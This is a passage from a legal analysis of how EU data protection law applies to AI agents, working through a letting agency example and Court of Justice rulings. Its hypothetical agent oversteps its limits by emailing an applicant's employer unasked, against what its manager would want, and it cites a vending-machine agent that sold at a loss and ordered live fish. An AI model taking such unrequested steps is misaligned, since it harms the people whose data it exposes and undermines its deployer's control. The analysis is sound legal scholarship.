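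The Court held that the centre could be a controller because it had commissioned the app for its own objective and helped to set its parameters, even if it had not agreed to specific processing operations. It could escape responsibility for the app's public release only if it had expressly objected beforehand, but it did not ask the company to remove its name until about six weeks after the release. The Court also held that separate decisions can create joint control if they complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of processing. Article 26 requires an agreement between parties that are already joint controllers, so failing to make one does not change their status.

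*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (Guild, 2024) reads *NVSC* as the Court's first ruling on responsibility for AI tools. On this reading, an organisation that commissions such a tool has the duties of a controller, and responsibility cannot rest with the tool. The conclusion is sound, but the judgment never mentions AI, as Guild acknowledges. It describes an app that asked users fixed questions, and the staff knew roughly what data it would collect. The judgment does not settle how specific a deployer's influence must be when the software picks its own questions.

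In these four cases, the Court extended responsibility to an organisation that relied on others to process the data. With AI agents, the deployer's responsibility is usually clear, and the dispute is over whether its supplier shares it. *Russmedia* (C-492/23), from December 2025, is closer to that question. In 2018 an anonymous user of Russmedia's Romanian marketplace website posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it, according to the Court's press release (2025). A Romanian court awarded her 7,000 euros, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia because it considered the company a mere host.

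The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser, although it had neither chosen the content nor known that it was false. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use allowed it to copy, change and pass on their content without giving a reason. It also influenced the means of publication by providing the marketplace. Such a company must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If the advertiser is someone else, the company must refuse publication unless the advertiser can prove explicit consent or another exception in Article 9 applies. It must also take security measures against unlawful copying of these advertisements, and it cannot rely on the liability exemption for hosting companies.

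If the letting agency's agent posts an advertisement that mentions the current tenant's illness, a property website with similar terms could have to stop it. Whether *Russmedia* applies to a company that merely runs an agent for a customer is much less certain. Woods (2025), a law professor at the University of Essex, notes that some commentators doubt how far the judgment applies to other situations. The duty to check advertisements addresses the danger of showing sensitive data to everyone on the internet, and an agent does not create that danger by reading a customer's mailbox. The Court's use of the terms of service as evidence is easier to apply to agent providers. A provider whose terms allow it to exploit its customers' emails for its own business will find it hard to argue that it acts only for them.

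### When the agent takes a step nobody asked for

Suppose the credit agency's service fails, so the agent looks for another way to check an applicant's income and emails her employer to ask whether she still works there. The employer did not know she was planning to move. Nobody at the letting agency requested the email, and the manager would have forbidden it if asked.

The case for holding the letting agency responsible is strong. The email served the agency's purpose of choosing a tenant, and the agency had given the agent an email tool and permission to use it without approval. Under *NVSC*, an organisation can be a controller without having agreed to the specific operation. *Jehovan todistajat* also supports holding the agency responsible, since the community in that case was responsible for notes that its members had decided to take. Picking a tool that chooses its own steps is a decision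 about means, which answers the possible objection that the agency chose only the purpose, while a controller determines both purposes and means. If picking such a tool did not count, a deployer could reduce its responsibility by supervising its agent less.

The agency's position would improve only slightly if it had written "never contact employers" in the agent's instructions. The relevant objection in *NVSC* was to another organisation's release of an app, whereas the letting agency kept running the agent itself. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court held that a company cannot escape paying compensation merely because an employee ignored its instructions. Software that ignored instructions would probably be no better an excuse. The instruction could still help the agency show it was not at fault, which matters because a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent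 breach.

The law firm Bristows argues that regulators and courts tend to assign responsibility to whoever can best protect people, and that this will often be an AI agent's developer, who can change the product for every customer. The Court's judgments do not go that far. The Court interprets "controller" broadly to protect people, but it still requires a controller to influence the processing for its own purposes. The GDPR also places few direct duties on those who only make products. Recital 78 says only that they should be encouraged to consider data protection, and Bristows accepts that the regulation is aimed at processing rather than the development of tools.

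A better argument against the provider comes from the limits *NVSC* places on a controller's responsibility for its processor. The controller is not responsible if the processor uses the data for its own purposes, departs from the controller's arrangements, or acts in a way to which the controller cannot reasonably have consented. In each case, the Court treats the processor as the controller. Suppose the software company had promised that the agent would write only to addresses on an approved list, and a fault in its service let the email through. The company would then probably be the controller for that email. This result fits Article 28(10) less easily than the Court's wording, because the article refers to a processor that determines purposes and means, and a company hardly determines either by making a mistake.

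This argument fails if the contract contained no such promise and the agency let the email tool send to any address. The email then falls within the arrangements the agency accepted, even if the agency did not want it sent.

Joint control would allow the applicant to turn to either company. Bristows sees it as a likely solution because it shares out responsibility without settling the difficult question. However, *NVSC* requires each joint controller to meet the definition of a controller independently, so contributing to the outcome is not enough. The software company may have influenced the means of processing if it designed the agent to look for a way round every failed call, but it also needs a purpose of its own. A provider that uses records of failed tasks to improve its product has such a purpose, at least for keeping those records. If it only collects a fee, it is less clear whether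 it has one. The Lithuanian court noted that the app company had no aim beyond payment, and the Court of Justice left that company's exact role for the national court to decide.

Under current case law, the letting agency is most likely the controller for the email to the employer. The software company may share or take over that role if it broke the agency's restrictions or pursued its own purposes. The Court of Justice has not yet applied these rules to a step an agent took without being asked, so a deployer that wants more certainty about who is responsible should limit the agent's tools and recipients in the contract as well as in the agent's instructions.

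### Whether fixed roles suit AI agents

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026) argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents defy the basic assumptions of laws such as the GDPR. In their view, consent and purpose limitation stop working when nobody can know in advance what an agent will aim to do. The same objection could apply to the concept of a controller, since it seems artificial to say that a company "determined" something it could not foresee. Nannini and colleagues report a similar concern about the AI Act, whose fixed roles become harder to apply when systems adapt, delegate and work through chains of tools.

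The GDPR's roles are less fixed than the AI Act's. Under *Fashion ID* they depend on the operation, so the same company can be a processor when it stores a note and a controller when it uses that note for research. A company can also be a controller without foreseeing every step. The Finnish community had not dictated the notes its members wrote, and the Lithuanian health centre could be responsible for operations it had never expressly agreed to. Bristows asks who the controller is if one agent builds another or gives it a task. The case law suggests that it is the person or company whose purposes the work serves.

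The objection is stronger for contracts. Article 28 requires terms with each processor that describe the data and the purpose, and an agent that finds a new translation service mid-task cannot wait for lawyers to agree on them. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services, which solves the problem because the agent can use no others. This makes the agent less flexible, but companies don't normally let new employees send customers' files to any website they choose either.

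### Roles in the letting agency example

The software company and the US model company take part in every tool call below, because the agent passes the result to the model. Both are processors as long as they use the data only for the letting agency's task.

| Tool | Who is the controller? | Other parties | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mailbox | The letting agency | The email host is a processor. | The host would be a controller for any scanning of the emails for its own advertising. |
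| Query tenant database | The letting agency | A company that hosts the database is a processor. If the agency hosts it, there is no other party. | A host that combined several agencies' records into a blacklist would be a controller, perhaps jointly with those agencies. |
| Fetch credit score | The letting agency, for sending the applicant's details and using the score | The credit agency is a separate controller for its files and its calculation. | The two could be joint controllers if they designed a scoring system for tenants together. |
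| Write memory | The letting agency | The software company stores the notes as a processor. | The software company would be a controller for using the notes to improve its product. |
| Send email | The letting agency | The email host is a processor. An employer that receives the email is a separate controller for its own copy. | The software company could be the controller for an email that its service sent in breach of the agency's restrictions. |

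## The legal basis for an agent's actions

Replacing a person with an agent does not in itself require a new lawful basis under Article 6. If an agent takes over from the clerk who booked an organisation's business trips and uses the same services, the AEPD regards this as the same processing, so the old basis still covers it. If the agent adds processing, the organisation needs a lawful basis for the added processing, and also an exception under Article 9 if it involves special category data.

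To tell the two apart, a deployer can compare the agent's work with the clerk's: whose data it uses, which data, for what purpose, what it keeps and who receives it. Suppose the letting agency's clerk used to open applications, check incomes and write to applicants. An agent that does only this needs no new basis. Four common changes have different results:

- The credit service fails, and the agent searches old correspondence for evidence of income. This brings in new data and new people, so it is additional processing.
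- The agent saves a note on each rejected applicant for future lettings. The purpose is new, so the agency needs a basis for it.
- The software logs every tool call to detect attacks. This is additional too, but the AEPD accepts legitimate interests as the basis for security measures that are necessary and proportionate.
- The model provider receives the text of the applications. If it is only a processor, the agency's existing basis normally covers this, although the agency must inform the applicants.

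An agent can also reduce processing, for example by blocking cookies that would let travel websites profile the clerk. The AEPD adds that using an AI agent is never a purpose in itself, so it cannot justify processing personal data.

### Contract

Article 6(1)(b) covers processing necessary to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps the data subject requests before signing one. Someone who applies for a flat has requested such steps, so contract is the natural basis for much of the agency's work.

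The Court of Justice interprets "necessary" strictly. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) began when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to stop combining users' Facebook data with data about their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Meta argued, among other things, that its contract with users covered this because it offered them a personalised service. The Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to what the contract promises the user, and that the controller must show it could not achieve the main object of the contract otherwise. It is not enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing is useful. The controller also cannot rely on the contract if a workable, less intrusive alternative exists. The Court doubted that a social network needed to personalise content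 in this way.

*Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025) applied the same test to a much smaller piece of data, the customer's title. The French railway company SNCF Connect made online ticket buyers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them in the customary way. The Court held that a transport contract does not require this, since the company could use a polite greeting that suits everybody. The company also said it needed the information for women-only carriages on night trains, but the Court replied that the company could ask only the passengers concerned. Under this judgment, it would be hard to justify having an agent guess an applicant's gender from a first name to write "Dear Ms".

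The letting agency can easily justify reading an application and answering it. A credit check on all 60 applicants is much harder to defend, because only one household can have the flat and the agency can wait until it has a preferred applicant. German regulators' joint guidance on tenant questionnaires likewise allows credit information only at the last stage, when the contract depends only on that information. With an agent, checking all 60 applicants takes no more effort than checking one, but convenience is irrelevant under the Court's test.

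Necessity concerns what happens to the data, so replacing a clerk with an agent changes little if the agent does exactly what the clerk did. The objection that a clerk is always the less intrusive alternative, because letting a flat never requires a language model, is therefore probably too broad. It is stronger when the agent does something the clerk did not, such as sending bank statements to a US company. The agency should then be able to explain why it did not leave the statements out or run a smaller model on its own computers.

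An agent provider can rely on its contract with a private subscriber to read her inbox, since that is the service she bought. The contract is a much weaker basis for using her emails to improve the product.

Some sectors rely on other legal bases. EU anti-money-laundering rules require letting agents to check customers' identities if the rent is at least 10,000 euros a month, so the basis for those checks is legal obligation. A housing authority would usually rely on its public task, because Article 6 bars public authorities from using legitimate interests when they perform their tasks.

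### Consent

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the data subject must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. In *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), a German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box for consent to advertising cookies. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the user had read the text beside it. The Court also required the company to tell users how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them.

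Consent is a weak legal basis for the letting agency because applicants who fear losing the flat do not choose freely, and those who agree can withdraw consent at any time. Consent works better for extras, such as keeping an unsuccessful application on file for the next flat, as long as refusing does not affect the current application.

An agent can collect consent on a controller's behalf by sending a request and recording the answer. The controller must be able to prove what the person agreed to, which is difficult if the agent words each request differently. Using a fixed text that the agent cannot alter solves this problem. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the withdrawal must apply everywhere the agent put the data. The AEPD suggests letting people set their choices separately for types of data, types of processing and recipients, perhaps with lists of what they allow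 and forbid.

It is less certain whether an agent can give consent for its user. The GDPR requires an indication of the data subject's own wishes, but it does not say that she must press the button herself. If she tells her agent to accept audience measurement on one newspaper's website and refuse everything else, the agent's click arguably carries out her choice. But if she asks it only to "find me a flat" and it clicks "accept all" because a banner is blocking the page, she has not chosen to accept. Her instruction was neither specific nor informed about the advertising companies behind the banner.

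*Orange Romania* (C-61/19, 2020) supports this distinction. Before customers signed their contracts, the telephone company's sales staff had ticked a box saying that the customers agreed to the company keeping a copy of their identity documents. The Court of Justice held that the signed contract did not prove consent. An agent acts for the user, whereas the staff worked for the company, but in both situations a tick made by someone else is weak evidence of what the data subject wanted. The Court does not appear to have ruled on consent given by an agent. A website that knows it is dealing with an agent should be cautious about treating the click as valid consent, because the website has to prove consent. Explicit consent to the use of special category data is even harder to prove.

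### Legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights outweigh them. It is the most flexible basis and therefore the one that deployers will probably use most. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the regulators adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, warn against treating it either as a last resort or as an easy default. All three of these conditions must be met:

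1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time, so a vague hope that the data may prove useful one day does not count.
2. The processing is necessary, meaning that the controller could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that restricts people's rights less.
3. The data subject's interests, rights and freedoms do not override the interest. This depends on the impact on the person, what the person could reasonably expect, and any extra measures that limit the impact.

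*KNLTB* (C-621/22, 2024) shows how the conditions work together. The Dutch tennis association had sold members' contact details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The Dutch regulator fined the association 525,000 euros, reasoning that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it. The Court disagreed, accepting that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not unlawful. But it doubted that the sale was necessary, because the association could have asked its members beforehand. It also doubted that members would expect a gambling company to receive their details, and pointed to the risk of addiction. It left the final assessment to the Dutch court.

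An agent that can search an archive for an applicant's payslips can usually also email the applicant and ask for one. This takes longer, but the applicant then decides what to send. Unless the agency has a good reason for not waiting, the point in *KNLTB* about asking first counts against the search.

The EDPB says the controller must carry out and document the assessment before the processing starts. An agent chooses its steps during the task, so nobody can assess each one in advance. The controller can instead assess types of tool calls, such as "search the applications folder for messages since the advertisement appeared", and block calls that fall outside them. An assessment that covers only "use of an AI agent to select tenants" is too vague about the data to be very useful.

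Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, calls this document a legitimate interests assessment. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025, defines the assessment by the same three elements and stresses the position of children. Companies take part in this supervision voluntarily, often before launch, so the regulator can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Meta, for example, updated its assessment and simplified its objection form before it began to train AI on European users' public posts in 2025. A small letting agency will not get this kind of attention, but it must still work through the same reasoning, on a scale that suits its business.

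Controllers must also tell people which interest they are pursuing. In *Mousse*, the Court treated this as a condition of relying on legitimate interests, so SNCF Connect could not use that basis if it had not told customers of the interest when it collected their titles. If an agent finds a new use for applicants' data halfway through a task, the controller probably cannot rely on legitimate interests for that use, however sensible it is.

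### Why a user's permission does not cover other people

A subscriber who gives an AI agent access to her mailbox also gives it access to other people's data. She can consent only to the processing of her own data, because the GDPR defines consent as an expression of the data subject's wishes. Her contract with the agent provider is not a legal basis for processing the other people's data either, because they are not parties to it. Similarly, an applicant who sends a letting agency a joint bank statement cannot consent for the partner whose salary appears on it.

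Asking every non-user for consent is unrealistic, because the provider would have to read the emails to find out whom to ask, and reading them is the processing it wants consent for. The EDPB addressed the same problem in its Guidelines 06/2020 on payment services, which concern apps that read a customer's bank account data, including who paid her and whom she paid. It called these people "silent parties" and considered their consent legally unfeasible. Instead, it accepted that the app company could rely on legitimate interests in performing its contract with the customer, provided that the silent parties' rights did not outweigh those interests. The company could not use the data for other purposes unless EU or national law allowed it.

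This reasoning fits mailbox agents well. The interest is the same, but the impact on the non-user is often greater, because an email can contain a friend's account of her divorce, while a bank transfer contains a name, an amount and perhaps a short reference.

A sender's expectations can count for or against the processing. Anyone who sends an email knows that the recipient may read it, file it, forward it or let software check it for spam. A friend therefore has little reason to object if an agent sorts her message into a folder, but much more if the agent compiles a profile of her from ten years of messages, or if the provider keeps them to train a model. Article 21 gives her a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but she can use it only if she learns that the agent exists.

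### One mailbox search

Suppose the letting agency's agent searches the mailbox for the flat's address, with no date limit, in order to find applications. It retrieves 140 messages from 38 people. (The other 34 applicants used a property website, whose messages do not contain the address.)

| Who wrote | People | Messages | Necessary for the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 26 | 62 | Yes |
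| Employers and former landlords giving references | 5 | 9 | Yes, for applicants still under consideration |
| Former tenants of the flat, mostly about repairs | 3 | 41 | No |
| Neighbours complaining about noise | 2 | 17 | No |
| The flat's owner | 1 | 8 | No, if the manager has already given the agent the owner's requirements |
| An employee of the agency | 1 | 3 | No |

The agency's interest in finding a reliable tenant is lawful, clear and current, so it meets the first condition. The search fails the second condition for 69 of the 140 messages, because a search limited to the applications folder and to the weeks since the advertisement appeared would have found the applications just as well. The agency therefore cannot argue that the agent had to read these 69 messages to know that they were irrelevant, and there is no need to balance the interests involved. Deleting the messages afterwards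 limits the harm but does not provide a legal basis for reading them.

This leaves 71 messages from 31 people. The agency can rely on contract for the applicants' own data, because they asked the agency to consider them. It needs to rely on legitimate interests for the five referees and for people who are mentioned in the messages but didn't write any.

The balance clearly favours the agency over the referees. They wrote their letters for the agency to read, they mostly give professional information, and the shortlist has little effect on them.

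The partner on the joint bank statement is a closer case. His income matters only if he is going to live in the flat, in which case he can expect the agency to look at it. Otherwise, the agent should ignore it. Even if he is moving in, the balance would probably turn against the agency if the agent ran a credit check on him without telling him, or saved a note about his spending at a betting shop. These steps affect him much more than reading one figure does, and he has had no chance to explain himself.

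Safeguards can improve the agency's position. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft on collecting web pages to train models, recommend precise collection criteria and filters that exclude certain kinds of data. These measures also suit a mailbox search. The agency could also have its software hide transactions on bank statements before the model receives them, and forbid the provider from keeping the text. With these limits, the narrower search should pass. This result doesn't extend to asking the agent to find out "everything we know about the applicants", because that would change the data, the impact and what people could expect.

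### Special category data that nobody asked for

Article 9's ban on processing special category data has no exception for legitimate interests, so a search that passes the balancing test can still be unlawful if it turns up such data. The Court has interpreted that ban broadly in three judgments that together cover much of what an agent reads.

In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing special category data. If an applicant called Thomas writes that he and his husband are looking for a flat, the email falls under Article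 9 on this reasoning. The Court did not limit its ruling to same-sex couples, so an email from Thomas and his wife may fall under it too.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacy for selling medicines through Amazon without customers' explicit consent. The medicines needed no prescription, and customers might have been buying them for someone else. The Court still held that the order details were health data, because they allowed conclusions about a customer's health with a certain degree of probability. The agent's note "income gap, probably illness" is therefore health data, even though it is a guess.

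In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that when a controller collects data as a block and cannot separate the items at that moment, a single sensitive item is enough for Article 9 to prohibit processing the whole set, unless an exception applies. It makes no difference whether the controller was looking for sensitive information or whether the information is correct. The agency therefore cannot rely on the fact that it did not seek information about the chemotherapy.

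Taken literally, the ban on processing sensitive data would make almost any search of a real mailbox unlawful, since a few hundred emails will nearly always mention an illness, a religious holiday or a trade union. A human clerk has the same problem in theory. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court accepted that a search engine cannot check every web page in advance. It held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A deployer could argue that the ban should be limited in a similar way when an agent finds one sensitive email.

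The argument has some force, but a letting agency controls its own mailbox far better than Google controls the web. It can restrict searches, filter results and separate one email from another. Being able to separate emails also helps it under *Meta*, because the rule on mixed data applies only if the controller cannot separate the items. The agency can keep sensitive messages apart by filtering them before they reach the model. If it instead sends 140 messages to the model in a single block, it comes much closer to Meta's position.

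Few of the exceptions in Article 9(2) are realistic for an agent:

- **Explicit consent** works if the person gives it for a stated purpose, such as an applicant who wants the agency to consider her wheelchair when choosing flats. Mentioning an illness in an email is not explicit consent to an agent's use of it.
- **Data that the person has manifestly made public** may cover a politician's published opinions. A private email does not qualify, and in *Meta* the Court required a clear choice to make the data accessible to the general public.
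- **Legal claims** can justify a search of old correspondence about a dispute, for example if a former tenant sues the agency over damp and asthma.
- **Employment and social security law** may cover an employer's agent that handles sick leave, if EU or national law or a collective agreement provides for the processing.
- **Health care** may cover a clinic's agent, if someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the processing.

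None of these covers a letting agency whose AI agent comes across a stranger's diagnosis. The agency can only make this less likely and ensure that the agent does not use, save or pass on what it finds. These steps considerably lower the risk of enforcement, but under the current wording of Article 9 they do not clearly make reading the diagnosis lawful.

### The proposed rule for AI

The Digital Omnibus would address both the legal basis under Article 6 and the ban in Article 9. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would let controllers rely on legitimate interests for processing "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or an AI model. The word "operation" matters to deployers because it extends the provision beyond training a model to running an agent on a mailbox. Under the Commission's text, controllers would still have to weigh their interests against the data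 subject's, could not rely on the provision where other laws explicitly require consent, and would have to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

The Council's position of October 2026 renumbers the provision as Article 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the article still covers development and operation and refers to Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test remains. It also requires safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

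Critics consider these safeguards much weaker than the Commission's. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union federation ETUCE, responded to a leaked draft in September. It complained that the Council had removed an exclusion for children and protections on data minimisation, transparency and objection. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the approved text would automatically make it lawful to use personal data for AI, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company. It adds that the references to Article 21 and Article 24, on technical and organisational measures, change nothing because both articles already apply.

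The claim that everything would become lawful automatically goes too far if Article 6(1)(f) continues to apply in full, as Cornelißen reports. ETUCE argues more convincingly that naming AI in the law could create a presumption that its use has great social value, which would favour the company whenever interests are balanced. noyb is only partly right about Article 21. The right to object currently exists only if the legal basis is legitimate interests or a public task. If Article 88bis extends it to every basis, an applicant whose data the agency processes under contract would gain a right to object. But Article 21 lets a controller continue processing if it has compelling grounds, so the right would be weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's text.

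Deployers also probably do not need the provision. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB had already accepted that legitimate interests can support the development and use of AI if the usual three conditions are met, and it gave the example of a conversational agent that assists users. The EDPB and the EDPS issued a later joint opinion on the whole Omnibus in February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), so that opinion addresses the Commission's version and not the Council's. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that special rules for one technology undermine the GDPR's neutrality. If a clerk and an AI agent at the letting agency read the same email for the same reason, it is hard to see why the law should favour the AI agent.

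Although the change is supposed to make compliance work easier, 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services also opposed it, while 20% supported it (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

The separate exception for special category data would probably be less useful for agents than for model developers. According to Cornelißen, it covers sensitive data that remain in training data incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, expressly excluded sensitive data collected through prompts while a system is in use. An email that an agent retrieves reaches the model as part of its prompt. If the final law keeps that exclusion,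 the agency will still have no exception for the email about chemotherapy.

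## Purpose limitation and data minimisation when an agent picks its own steps

A lawful basis covers processing only for a particular purpose. Because an AI agent picks its steps during the task, the letting agency must make sure that each step serves a purpose for which the agency may use the data (purpose limitation) and uses no more data than that purpose requires (data minimisation).

### A purpose stated in advance

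Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, C-77/21, 2022), the Court of Justice explained that the organisation must identify the purpose by the time it collects the data, and must state it clearly.

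The GDPR does not define "specified". In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators said that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague on their own. "Manage my inbox" has the same weakness, because it names an activity without saying what it is for. Deleting newsletters, answering an applicant and compiling a list of tenants who complain a lot are all ways of managing an inbox, so nobody could say that a given tool call fell outside the purpose.

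An instruction is not the same thing as a purpose, though. If the agency collects emails in order to let and maintain flats, that remains its purpose however carelessly an employee words a prompt, so a vague prompt is not automatically a breach. But it leaves the model to work out which of the agency's purposes applies, and the agency would then struggle to demonstrate that the agent kept to any of them. Narrower wording helps, although it doesn't solve everything:

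| Instruction | Specific purpose? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Manage my inbox." | No | Any use of any message |
| "Sort new messages into enquiries, repairs and invoices." | Yes | Very little. The agent has no reason to open old messages or write to anyone. |
| "Answer applicants' questions about viewing times for the flat." | Yes | How far back the agent may search, and whose calendars it may open |
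| "Use the inbox to find the most reliable tenant." | Yes | Almost everything about the data. The agent could read years of correspondence and still be pursuing the stated purpose. |

The household exemption usually means that a private user doesn't have to state a purpose when she tells her own agent to manage her inbox, but her provider must state one for anything it does with the mailbox as a controller.

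### Using the data for something else

The second part of purpose limitation matters when an agent takes data from one tool and uses them in another. If the data subject has not consented to the new purpose and no suitable EU or national law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider at least these five factors:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the data subject and the controller
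- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are special category data or concern criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the data subject
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to Digi's data on about 322,000 people and sent the company a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros, because it had kept the data for nearly 18 months for no purpose.

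The Court of Justice held that copying data into a new database is further processing, as is anything else a controller does with data after collecting them. The compatibility test applies only if the new purpose differs from the original one. Digi argued that the purpose was the same, since the copy kept subscribers' data available while it fixed the errors. The regulator considered testing a separate purpose, and the Court assessed the case on that assumption. It found that correcting errors was specifically linked to performing customers' contracts, because errors could disrupt the service. The copying also matched what customers could expect, and nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. Purpose limitation therefore did not rule out the test database, although the Hungarian court still had to verify the facts.

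However, the Court held that keeping the copy after the tests breached the separate principle of storage limitation, whether or not the company had simply forgotten to delete it. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court annulled the regulator's first decision, but the late deletion still counted as a breach.

Every time the letting agency's AI agent copies a tenant record into its notes or the model's input, it carries out further processing in this sense. Often the purpose stays the same, so the compatibility test does not arise. For example, an agent that copies an applicant's income from an email into the shortlist is still helping to choose a tenant. The test may arise, however, if the import of the 60 applications fails and the agent copies them into a temporary file to find the error, or if it uses a former tenant's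 old repair requests to rank her new application lower.

| Factor | Copying applications to find an error | Using repair requests to rank an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, because the agency cannot assess applications it cannot open | Weak, because the agency collected the requests in order to carry out repairs |
| Context | Applicants expect the agency to keep its systems working. | Tenants need to report defects and do not expect the agency to hold this against them. |
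| Nature of the data | Mostly financial, with some health details | Mostly about the flat, but a complaint about damp may mention asthma |
| Consequences | Hardly any, if the copy stays secure and the agency deletes it | She may lose the flat. |
| Safeguards | Restricted access and deletion after the repair | Few that would help, because the agency has to identify her in order to rank her |

The first use is probably compatible and the second probably is not. Unpaid rent would be harder to judge. The agency recorded it to manage the earlier tenancy, but that purpose is much closer to choosing a reliable tenant, and few people would be surprised that a landlord remembers it.

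Bird & Bird describe the five factors as examples and add that meeting even one may be enough. A deployer should not rely on this, because the Court said the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" and for respecting what people can legitimately expect. Strong encryption, for instance, does not create such a link or ensure that those expectations are respected.

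Digi's employees made one copy for a reason they could explain, whereas an agent may copy data dozens of times during a task without anybody deciding on each copy. The lack of a human decision probably does not help the deployer. If forgetting about a database is no defence to keeping it too long, a deployer can hardly defend an incompatible use by saying that the model chose it.

It is less clear whether a compatible new use needs its own lawful basis. Under recital 50 it does not, but in *Digi* the Court repeated that all processing must comply with Article 5 and meet one of the conditions in Article 6, and a recital cannot create an exception by itself. The agency avoids the dispute if it can also name a lawful basis for the new use.

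### Whether anyone can state an agent's purpose in advance

In its report on agents, the ICO (2026), the British regulator, warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly so that they cover every operation an agent could perform (chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*). It recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. It also expects that more capable agents may find new uses for personal data by themselves, including data collected for another purpose.

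The report has limited weight in the EU. It applies the UK GDPR, which began as a copy of the EU regulation but which the UK Parliament has since amended. The ICO also describes the report as early thinking rather than guidance or formal regulatory expectations. However, the data minimisation passage it quotes is still the same as the EU's, so the ICO's reasoning is useful as an argument.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) consider the warning a technical misunderstanding. They argue that an agent's purpose can be too wide only if its programming allows it, because its standing instructions and the tools it may use strictly limit that purpose. If an agent reads more than it needs, the developer failed to restrict its access. This view rightly places responsibility on the developer. It also leads to a practical remedy, since an agent with no access to the tenant database cannot misuse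 old repair requests.

But purpose limitation concerns what the controller may use data for, and an agent's permissions only determine what it can do. The letting agency's agent needs the mailbox tool to read applications, but the same tool with the same permissions would let it profile the neighbours who complained about noise. Standing instructions come closer to a purpose, but a model may misapply them, so "strictly" is too strong. Elsewhere in the same paper, Osmond and Jego criticise the AI Act for relying on a fixed "intended purpose" when an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable to the developer. The two claims are compatible only if the tools limit the possible steps without determining which one the agent takes, in which case a stated purpose is still needed to limit how the data is used within that range.

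The criticism also misses part of the ICO's point. A company that records its purpose as "to assist the business in any way" has defined it too broadly, even if its agent never does anything unexpected. The ICO does address design. Its report treats the choice of data, tools and controls as one of the key findings, and gives connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need as an example of poor implementation.

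Other scholars doubt that anyone can specify the purposes at all. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen make this objection to the GDPR. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make a related one to the AI Act, which in their view assumes that people can set meaningful limits on a system when they deploy it. They begin with an experiment by Anthropic, whose model Claude ran an office vending machine and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

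The experiment is good evidence that an agent's steps are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that its purposes are. The purpose was clear throughout, which was to sell things that employees want at a profit. People could recognise that the fish didn't serve this purpose without having foreseen them. The GDPR requires a controller to specify the purpose, not every step towards it, and in *Digi* the Court accepted that the compatibility test leaves the controller some flexibility.

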